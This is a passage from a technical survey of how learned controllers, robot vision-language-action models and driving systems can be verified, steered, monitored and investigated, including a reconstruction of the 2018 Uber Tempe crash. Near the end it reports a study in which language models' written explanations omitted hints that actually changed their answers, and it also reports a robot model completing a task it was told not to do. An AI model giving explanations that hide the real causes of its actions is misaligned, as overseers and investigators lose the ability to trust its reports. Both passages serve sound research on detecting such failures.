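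The results for the cart are less clear. The team proved that four loops exist for the deep network, but in these the pole only wobbles within about four degrees of upright. In one setting, the small network's worst run had a penalty of 2.7 million, compared with about 41,000 for the formula. In another, the deep network's worst penalty was 35 times the formula's. The extended version lists five bad runs for each formula in each setting, so readers cannot tell from the count how common such runs are.

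Cyranka and colleagues suggest that controllers become more robust as they gain parameters. They tested only one deep network on each of two tasks, which is little evidence for a general rule, and the cart results partly contradict it. But the pendulum loops do show that a readable formula can fail in ways that reading it does not reveal. The formula gives the motor command at one moment, while a loop results from dozens of successive commands and the motion between them. ACAS Xu had the same gap between single answers and whole flights. A careful reader might have distrusted the division by cos θ, which produces enormous values when the pendulum is nearly horizontal. The team also considered this and built formulas that divide only by constants, but those had loops too.

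### The hardest tasks so far

Readable controllers now match neural networks on many small tasks. *BASIL* (2025) reports that rules found by evolutionary search performed as well as deep reinforcement learning on most of the control benchmarks tested. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a program for landing a simulated spacecraft. The best version has 59 lines and uses different rules for high, middle and low altitudes. It succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 60% for a neural network, but its average reward was lower, at 144 against 214. The search scored each program on ten landings, and if the final percentages also come from ten, the success rates differ by one landing.

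Some researchers have also claimed that programs perform better than neural networks in unfamiliar conditions. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) re-examined earlier comparisons and found that part of the apparent advantage came from factors the experimenters had not controlled.

Kohler and colleagues distilled some fairly readable controllers that reached the target scores for Pong, which has 20 input numbers, and for the half-cheetah, which has 17. None of the readable ones reached the target score for Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 input numbers. Researchers are still trying to make distilled trees smaller. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches step by step so that a person can see whether each cut changes the tree's decisions.

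For harder tasks, researchers keep neural networks for the detailed movements and make only the top-level decisions readable. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules for every small action become too complicated to read, so its rules choose among neural skills instead. In Seaquest, for example, a rule can send the submarine to the surface when oxygen is low, and a network does the steering. The paper reports results competitive with ordinary deep reinforcement learning.

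*HuGo* (Choi, Ye et al., 2026) did something similar with a humanoid robot. A language model wrote programs that set where the robot walks, where it puts its hands and how high it holds its body, and a fixed neural network turned these commands into joint movements. In simulation, the best of ten programs succeeded in about 76% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task. A neural network trained to give the same commands never exceeded 12%. On the real robot, the best button-pressing program succeeded in 14 of 15 trials. Another button-pressing program fell from 90% in simulation to 20% on the robot because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. The language model added a margin to the target position and made the robot press for longer, which brought success back to 90%.

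An engineer can check that correction in the code, but cannot tell from the program whether the robot will keep its balance while reaching, because that depends on the network below it. A safety case for the humanoid would still need separate evidence for that network.

### Camera images

Nearly all of these controllers receive meaningful numbers rather than images. VIPER's Pong tree receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the network it learned from played from images. Kohler et al. and Emunds et al. gave their controllers lists of objects. The humanoid's programs relied on a motion-capture system that tracked the robot and the objects around it.

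A decision tree could take pixels directly, but a reader can't tell from a question such as "is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.6?" whether a pedestrian is present. Engineers therefore need to turn the image into objects first, usually with another network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies* notes that recent work on readable controllers assumes such a network is available.

The readable part can still be worth having. If a car's rule is to brake whenever an object is within ten metres, an assessor can check that rule completely. But if the network that supplies the distance places a pedestrian at 30 metres who is really at eight, the car will not brake. Daedalean's landing aid also combines a network with a readable part, and most of the difficulty in assuring it comes from the network.

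### The dispute over requiring interpretability

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because if it matched the model everywhere, people could use it instead of the model. Rudin also rejects the common belief that accurate models have to be opaque, at least for data with meaningful features. In one example, a few short rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as accurately as a proprietary system used in American courts. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

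This rule is conditional, and on the evidence here its condition holds for Pong but not for Seaquest. Even when the condition seems to hold, people can disagree about what counts as interpretable. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that small trees can solve certain mazes optimally, and concluded that there need not be a trade-off between interpretability and performance. Kohler and colleagues cite this proof, but note that each question in those trees may combine several inputs, and ask how anyone knows that people can understand them.

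London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that medicine often manages without this kind of understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still unclear. Trials showed that these drugs help, while some treatments with convincing explanations turned out to be useless or harmful. London would therefore judge a system by its tested accuracy and restrict it to the tasks it was tested on. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, adds that interpretability is a vague concept and mostly a means to other ends, such as justified confidence or detecting discrimination. If people can reach those ends in other ways, they don't need to understand the model.

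The pendulum results support London's doubts about plausible mechanisms, since the published formula makes sense and still fails. They also show that the choice of test matters, because the formula and the deep network had almost identical averages in the training simulator (−150 and −149), and only tests under changed conditions showed a clear difference between them.

The comparison with drugs is also weaker for rare, catastrophic failures. By the 3/T rule, a trial in which 3,000 patients have no serious reaction is evidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a drug that treats a serious illness, if doctors keep watching for rarer reactions afterwards, but it is far higher than one failure in a billion flight hours. Krishnan's argument is easier to apply, because proofs and runtime monitors can also justify confidence without an understanding of the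 model. Rudin's rule still has a practical advantage where a readable controller performs equally well, since engineers can often verify and repair it more easily.

### Why examining a network differs from examining a pilot

The case of human pilots seems to support London and Krishnan's view. Authorities license pilots after training, examinations and flight tests, without inspecting their brains. In the United States, an airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying for the full licence. But 1,500 hours without an accident are only evidence that a pilot's accident rate is below about one in 500 hours, so these hours cannot by themselves justify passengers' trust in pilots.

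Much of that trust comes from what examiners already know about people. Someone who can land safely on a runway with painted markings will almost certainly recognise one without them, so the examiner doesn't need to test it. People also tend to fail in known ways, such as through tiredness or distraction, which airlines can guard against by limiting working hours and putting two pilots in the cockpit. Nobody has comparable knowledge of networks, so an examiner would have to test a network on runways without markings too.

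Every copy of a network has the same faults, so a whole fleet could fail in the same situation. Pilots differ, so one pilot's odd habit affects only that pilot's flights, and a colleague may notice it. A pilot can also recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. A network can do this only to the extent that its developers have built and tested a way to detect such situations.

In other respects a network is easier to test than a pilot. Engineers can run it through millions of simulated landings, repeat a failure exactly, and apply the results to every identical copy. But they have to choose the tests without knowing which mistakes to expect.

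## Looking inside robot models that turn images and instructions into actions

The readable controllers that match neural networks mostly do one task and take a short list of meaningful numbers as input. Many robotics teams are building vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are much harder to read. A VLA is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Nobody can read a whole VLA, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability have found parts that correspond to words or events, and have changed what a robot does by adjusting them.

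Developers usually take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. The network divides its inputs into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes two common designs. OpenVLA outputs movements the way a chatbot outputs words, choosing one token after another from a fixed list. π0.5 adds a smaller network, the action expert, which takes in the main network's activations and generates a short sequence of smooth movements.

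OpenVLA has 7 billion weights and π0.5 about 3 billion, compared with 138 million for the largest network in the 2025 verification competition. Closed-loop proof tools work only on far smaller networks. Even a much faster tool would need a property to check, and a mug is as hard to define in pixels as a runway. Replacing a VLA with a decision tree is also impractical, because the tree would rely on another network to find the objects and would need rules for every instruction that someone might give.

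### How engineers match directions to words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied a method from research on language models to robots. Each layer of a VLA contains a feed-forward block, which computes

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

The v's, called value vectors, are lists of numbers that stay fixed after training. The a's, called activations, depend on the current images and instruction. OpenVLA has about 352,000 value vectors.

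The network's final step converts a list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A value vector has the same length as that list, so engineers can put one through the final step and see which tokens score highest. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and the final step used the first as the score for "slow" and the second as the score for "up". A value vector of (0.9, 0.1) would then get the label "slow". In one real model, the top ten tokens for one value vector include "slow", "slowest", "calm" and "calmer".

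To steer the robot, engineers choose a group of vectors with similar labels and set their activations to a fixed number while the robot runs. If the example vector's activation was 0.5 and they set it to 10, the block's output changes by 9.5 × (0.9, 0.1), or (8.55, 0.95). This pushes the network strongly towards "slow" and slightly towards "up", so even a well-labelled vector can have side effects.

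The labels for these vectors are imprecise. Häon and colleagues counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. One of the six vectors they used for "low" has "high" as its second-ranked token, and half of their group for "slow" consists of vectors for "safe". They also found that a vector's meaning could shift between models and tasks.

### Steering in simulation and on a real arm

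In simulation, the team steered OpenVLA on ten tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with ten attempts per task for each setting. On average, the end of the arm moved 28% further with "fast" vectors than with "slow" ones. The effect size d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results, ranged from −0.09 to 1.42. The effect was large in some settings, but in at least one it was close to zero and slightly in the wrong direction. The team did not measure how often the arm still completed its task.

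To control a real arm, the team used π0-FAST, a model with 3 billion weights. They trained it on 75 demonstrations of moving a toy penguin at three heights and 120 of moving a toy seal at three speeds, without mentioning height or speed in the instructions. They then switched on six vectors at a time and collected ten runs per setting. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the smallest movements per step. Both worked better than adding "low" or "slow" to the instruction, and six random vectors changed little. The "high" and "fast" vectors also had little effect, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast.

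In the speed test, the team calculated the movements that each steered version would make, but the arm executed only those of the unsteered model. The test therefore shows that steering changed the next proposed movement, not that a steered robot could finish the task slowly. In a real run, each slower movement would change the next camera image.

Such effects can build up. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that steering at a fixed strength once raised the arm's path so much that the arm hit the top of a microwave. Its remedy is to adjust the strength at every step according to how the arm is moving. With the best version of this method, the robot succeeded in about 74% of attempts when steered for height and 76% when steered for speed.

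### Splitting activations into features

One value vector often mixes several concepts, because a network represents more concepts than each list has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that is meant to separate them. Researchers record the VLA's activations and train the autoencoder to rebuild each list as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training minimises

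(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at once. Researchers then compare each feature's activity with video of the robot to work out what the feature represents.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, examined 120 features from OpenVLA and π0.5 by hand and found a recognisable meaning for 95 of them. But depending on the model and its training data, an automatic classifier labelled 89% to 99.5% of all features as memorised, meaning they respond to particular training episodes or scenes. These percentages are rough because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset.

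A few features were general. One was active whenever the gripper was above an object the robot was about to pick up. When the team amplified it in simulation, the robot hovered over the object and never grasped it. Amplifying a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. But many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue that the finding of widespread memorisation depends on the method. Swann and colleagues had averaged the activations of all tokens at each moment. Ahmed and colleagues analysed each token separately and kept a feature's name only if it still fitted in new episodes. On OpenVLA, they found features whose names still fitted for new starting positions and for a task that was not in the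 autoencoder's training data.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide some support for this objection in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They ran robots on activations rebuilt by an autoencoder instead of the originals. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of attempts when the autoencoder treated tokens separately but in only 3% when it averaged them. For a smaller model, SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference.

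Other work is also mixed on how well features carry over. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier steering as often inconsistent, off-target or weak. It groups three directions into each feature and uses a few of these features to redirect the arm's predicted reach from one object to another. In 52 new combinations of scene and instruction, these features reproduced 84% to nearly 100% of the effect of replacing the full activations. But *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026), which studies a related type of robot model, found that different tasks did not always share an internal representation of a disturbance such as a moved camera.

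### Where features mislead

Amplifying a feature can have a different effect from the one its name suggests. When Ahmed and colleagues amplified motion features in OpenVLA, 12 of 14 worked as expected, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, the features moved the arm along the correct axis but in the opposite direction. For example, amplifying the feature for one direction cut movement that way from 36% of steps to 6%. An engineer who amplified a "slow down" feature to slow the arm could therefore speed it up instead.

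The dictionary can also miss something the robot needs. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced the activations in a middle layer of OpenVLA with versions rebuilt from the dictionary. The rebuilt activations captured 99.9% of the variation in the originals, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. The team attributes the drop to tiny errors that changed which movement token the model chose, causing mistakes to accumulate. The same procedure barely affected π0.5, so a high reconstruction score is not enough to tell whether a robot will still work with the rebuilt activations.

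Removing a feature can be just as hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues found that removing one feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, probably because several features carried the same concept. In contrast, Jin and colleagues found that removing any one of the highest-ranked features from π0.5's action expert usually reduced success almost to zero. Such a drop shows that the robot depends on the feature, but it doesn't show what the feature represents.

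Grant and colleagues also tested whether VLAs aim for objects or for remembered positions. They recorded activations while a robot did one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. In simulation, π0.5 followed the path from the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a similar test on a real arm, the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. The team concludes that these models tie movements to fixed coordinates. However, the inserted activations came from the last two layers of the action expert, where the movement may already be settled, and the arm went to the moved object when no activations were inserted. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what those layers contain than of how the whole model locates objects.

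In a simpler test with a more worrying result, π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 attempts when instructed not to do it.

### Alarms that use internal activations

Engineers can also use activations to predict failure. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network, called a probe, on a VLA's final-layer activations from successful and failed attempts. The probe then gives a failure score at each moment of a new attempt. Such a probe can warn of a failure without indicating the cause.

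Ahmed and colleagues built a failure alarm from named features so that it could also explain its warnings. They measured how often the alarm scored a failed attempt higher than a successful one, where 50% is chance. For π0.5 in simulation, it did so 99.1% of the time, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. On a real arm, the rate was 70% for one task and 60% for another, neither clearly better than chance. They attribute the weaker results to short recordings, since the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A variant chosen in advance did better, catching 8 of 11 failures on the first task with one false alarm. The explanations were less reliable than the alarms, giving the correct type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA attempts.

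*VLA-FAIL* (2026) reports that its alarm based on internal activations can miss a failure when those activations stay close to the ones in the training data. It adds a second alarm for inconsistent plans, but some failures still go undetected or are detected late. An alarm also has to come early enough to be useful. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) points out that earlier statistical guarantees did not cover false alarms and timely detection together, a problem that also matters for conformal alarms.

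### Testing the claim "the arm slows near a person"

Suppose the developers of a kitchen robot want to include this claim in a safety case. They first need a testable version, such as "whenever a person is within one metre, the arm moves at no more than 0.25 metres per second". Suppose they have also found a feature that is active when a person is near.

| What the claim requires | Evidence that features can supply | Evidence still missing |
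|---|---|---|
| The model detects every nearby person | The feature is active in new scenes with people close by | How often it stays inactive when someone is there, including people who are crouching or partly hidden |
| Detecting a person slows the arm | Switching the feature on slows the arm in an empty room, and switching it off removes the slowing when someone is near | The same result for other tasks and instructions, on a real arm |
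| Nothing else cancels the slowing | A list of known features that affect speed | A reason to believe that the list is complete |
| The arm slows enough, and in time | An estimate of the intended speed from the activations | Measured speeds and stopping distances |

Tests of whether features are named correctly can miss the most dangerous errors. Ahmed and colleagues required a precision of at least 90%, meaning that the named event was occurring at least 90% of the time when the feature was active. A feature that responds to 30 of 100 nearby people and is never active otherwise has perfect precision, but it misses the other 70, and the robot could hit any of them. The researchers' rule also sets a minimum share of events that a feature must detect, but this minimum is meant to exclude chance matches, and a safety case would need a much higher one.

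The switching experiments in the second row would be stronger evidence than a heat map, because they would show that the feature affects the arm's movement. They would not show that the developers have found every feature that matters. An instruction to hurry, for example, might raise the speed through features that nobody has examined. Large changes to features could also cause sudden movements near people, so Jin and colleagues limited how strongly they changed them on a real arm.

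Buurmeijer and colleagues offer a way to impose a limit from inside the model. They estimate a quantity, such as speed, from the activations x using a linear formula, w·x + b. If the estimate is too high, they add the smallest correction that brings it down to the limit:

correction = (limit − estimate) × w / ‖w‖²

If w is (0.3, 0.4), the estimate is 0.5 and the limit is 0.25, then the correction is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the estimate to exactly 0.25. In simulation and on a real arm, the method helped π0.5 stay within limits while still doing its tasks, and it added only about 1% to the computing time. But the formula guarantees only that the estimate meets the limit, so the arm can still move too fast if the estimate is wrong.

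The developers therefore also need ordinary tests, with far more runs than the ten per setting that Häon and colleagues made on the real arm. Ten runs without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 26%.

A guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend would be easier to justify for this claim. A laser scanner could measure the distance to anything near the robot, and ordinary code could limit the motors' speed, whether or not the VLA detects a person. Features would then be most useful for choosing tests. For example, if the person feature is weak for people in aprons, the team should run more tests with people in aprons.

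Other claims have no such simple guard. Swann and colleagues note that a home robot must also handle sharp objects appropriately. A laser scanner cannot reliably tell a knife from a spoon, so a guard for that claim would probably need its own learned component. The developers would then have more reason to study the VLA's features, but they would still lack the evidence in the table's last column.

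## The 2018 Tempe crash and the investigation of driving systems

Accident investigators might need to understand a network. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The NTSB explained nearly everything the car did, but not why the software never recognised a pedestrian.

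### How the car predicted movement

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a laser scanner (lidar), eight radars and eleven cameras. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), software combined the sensor data to detect objects and label each as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The labels presumably came from learned predictors, though the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the sensors and rules in detail but only outlines the labelling.

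The next steps followed rules that engineers had apparently written by hand. The software assigned goals to objects based on their labels. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict that they would cross if it had measured their movement and kept the label "pedestrian" throughout.

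Measuring movement requires at least two positions:

sideways speed = (position now − earlier position) / time between them

Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and was 6.75 metres away half a second ago. The person is approaching at 1.5 metres per second and will reach the path in four seconds. Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. If the label had just changed, the software would have only the 6-metre position and could not calculate the person's speed.

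### The last six seconds

The operator looked down towards her phone about six seconds before impact. The car's records show what the software did after that.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | Label changes, history lost |
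| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane | History lost at each change |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Label changes, history lost |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | History lost; software plans to steer around her |
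| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering around her no longer possible; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator, who looked up about a second before impact, turns the wheel |

The lost history explains only some of the software's wrong predictions. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had kept one label long enough to have some history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would.

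Uber had included the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though braking hard could have made the impact less severe.

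The limits on braking probably mattered at least as much as the delay. Uber capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and let it build by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed more than a second to reach the cap. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately within these limits would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later let braking build four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties by the same calculation.

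### Failures of perception, rules and management

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, several times the distance it needed to stop. The perception software then failed to label her correctly, and its labels for her changed. The software combined sensor data using a priority scheme that favoured some sensors and more recent detections. This scheme may have contributed to the changing labels, so the failure may not be entirely due to a learned component.

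The software's rules turned a wrong label for the pedestrian into a wrong prediction of her path. A person moving steadily towards the car's lane is a hazard whether the software classifies her as a pedestrian, a bicycle or an unknown object. If engineers had designed the software to keep her earlier positions when her label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere, the car might have braked in time even if the software had never classified her as a pedestrian.

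Uber's managers had also removed other protections, including Volvo's emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's software drove, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. In effect, Uber gave up an independent guard of the kind Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test with a dummy, the standard car also either avoided the collision or slowed down a great deal.

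About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. However, the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

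The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### What the records could establish

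The NTSB reached these findings without an account of any network's internals. It had a record of the software's labels and predicted paths at each moment, and design information that explained how the labels led to the paths. The investigators needed both. For instance, the repeated switch to "stationary" would have been hard to understand without the rule about lost history.

The records also showed why the car slowed from 44.6 to 40.5 mph in the last few seconds. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact for a right turn at the next intersection, so it was not a reaction to Herzberg.

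The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction, and a streaming company's records showed that her account was playing a television programme. In the car's video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but when police drove the same car along the road under the same lighting, an officer could see a stand-in from 637 feet (194 metres). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking in time to prevent the crash.

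It is still unclear why the software assigned the labels it did. The NTSB attributes the failure to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. That explains why the software gave her no goal, but not the labels, since the same report describes how the software could predict the path of someone it had labelled a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. The bicycle at her side may have caused the classifier to mislabel her, or the training data may have included too few people pushing bicycles at night. The lidar may also have returned too few points at that distance.

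Engineers could have tested some of these possibilities by replaying the sensor data with the bicycle removed, or by running the software on many recordings of people pushing bicycles. Saliency maps or internal features might have helped them choose which recordings to try first. Uber's other Volvos used the same software, so the answer mattered for them too.

Uber replayed the crash data with software from September 2018. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, at a distance of 88 metres, and started to brake more than four seconds before impact. This is evidence that the later software would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which change was responsible. Uber had revised the prediction rules, the emergency braking and other parts of the software, and tested them all together in the replay.

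### When one network does the whole task

Investigators could follow Uber's software because it worked in stages and stored the results of each. An end-to-end system uses a single network for everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. In October 2026 Japan presented a paper on such systems to the UN group that writes rules for automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, the paper lists more flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps as advantages. It also lists three concerns: people can see little of how the system decides, engineers may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

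If an end-to-end network had been driving the car in Tempe, and the car had recorded its camera images, speed, steering and planned path, the NTSB could still have established that the operator was looking at her phone, that Volvo's automatic braking was disabled, and that the car failed to brake for a visible person. It could not have found a discarded tracking history or a wrong label if the network had no separate steps for tracking and labeling objects. It might also have been unable to tell whether the car was slowing for the turn or for Herzberg.

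Safety methods that divide driving into stages are also harder to apply to end-to-end cars. The international standard ISO 34502 derives its hazardous scenarios from problems in perception, decision and control, according to Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2024). Engineers can still test an end-to-end car in fog, which is a perception hazard, but if it fails, they cannot easily tell whether it missed the pedestrian or detected her and responded wrongly.

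Investigators can still replay the images through the network, and this may be their best tool. They could erase Herzberg from the images, or remove only the bicycle, and see whether the planned path changes. They would need the exact network, the exact timing of the images and, if the network carries information over from earlier images, the contents of that memory. Otherwise the car in the replay might behave differently from the real one, and investigators would not know which mismatch was responsible.

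Developers can add readable outputs to an end-to-end driving network, such as a display of the vehicles and people around the car. The display is useful evidence of why the car acted as it did only if the driving depends on the same information. Uber's system calculated an object's predicted path from the label it had given that object, so a wrong label could explain a wrong path. In an end-to-end network, one branch might display a pedestrian while another steers the car as if the road were empty.

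### Written explanations

Some driving models also generate verbal explanations of their driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, which the company presented in 2025, generates a short account of the causes behind its next manoeuvre and a path to follow. Its developers trained it to make the text and the path agree. Agreement is helpful, but it does not show that the text describes the real cause. If an end-to-end model driving a car in Tempe had output "slowing for a person in the road", the text would have matched the car's slowing even if the upcoming turn was the only cause.

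Experiments with language models give reason to doubt that a model's explanation includes everything that influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. The hint appeared in well under half of the models' explanations for those answers. The questions were in text and unrelated to driving, so the rate for a driving model could be higher or lower.

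Developers could test a driving model in a similar way. If it writes that it is braking for a cyclist, they can remove the cyclist from the images and check whether it still brakes. They can also replace the written reason with a different one and see whether the path changes. If neither change has any effect, the explanation was probably not the cause. A model that passes in a thousand situations could still give a false reason in an accident, so investigators should repeat the test on the accident they are investigating.

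### What approval requires

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two matching versions. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, which the United States, Canada and China have joined. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. An official of the working party behind the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave roughly one month, but January better fits the 1958 agreement's procedure, which gives members six months to object, according to the European Commission (2025).

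The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, which Uber lacked in 2018, and to show that their test methods are credible. Manufacturers must submit a safety case and provide evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. They must also monitor vehicles in service and report on their performance. Each vehicle must store safety-relevant data, a requirement similar to EASA's data-recording objective for aircraft. A co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

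In-service monitoring can use measurements taken from outside the network. The European Commission tested several such measurements on driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Of those reported, distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, scoring a crash as riskier than normal driving in about 88% of comparisons. Such measurements can warn of danger before anyone is hurt, which crash counts often cannot. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode before the Tempe crash, but in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Counting how often the system changed an object's label might have revealed more, but an end-to-end network may not label objects.

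None of these published provisions requires a manufacturer to show how a network works internally. The closest is a proposal to clarify how authorities should treat collisions during approval testing. Under SAE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to analyse the root cause of any such collision that involved the automated system, explain it, and show that they had dealt with the system's part in it. The discarded history would have been a good explanation in Uber's case. The manufacturer of an end-to-end car might offer "too few training images of people pushing bicycles", and an authority would have to decide whether retraining and new tests are enough to support that explanation.

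UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is also built around a safety case. It sets out what the argument should cover, including machine learning, and lets developers choose their technology. A developer could use interpretability as evidence, but the standard does not require it.

The global regulation does not by itself bind manufacturers in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement must first decide whether to adopt the rules into its own law. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until July 2027.

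The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can still investigate cars already on the road. In October 2025 it opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which Tesla describes as end-to-end, after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lanes. The software falls outside the new UN rules because it requires a driver's supervision. NHTSA began by examining what the cars did and whether drivers had enough warning to intervene, which it can study without being able to interpret the neural network.

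The UN rules may become more specific about end-to-end systems. Japan proposes to identify the problems, discuss whether these systems need separate requirements, and amend the rules if necessary. The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through the manufacturer's processes for data, testing and updates, which would avoid technical tests for each product. A new working group is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

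## Conformal prediction around a robot's motion planner

In Tempe, the car's software predicted that Herzberg would stay still or move along the next lane, and the car drove on as if the prediction were right. A planner can allow for such errors if its designers know how large they usually are. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) measures the errors of an opaque network that predicts where pedestrians will walk, and makes a simulated robot keep clear of the whole area in which each person is likely to be. The paper then proves a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone, without looking inside the network.

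### From prediction errors to a route

The network is a social LSTM, which keeps a running summary of each pedestrian's past positions and accounts for the people nearby.

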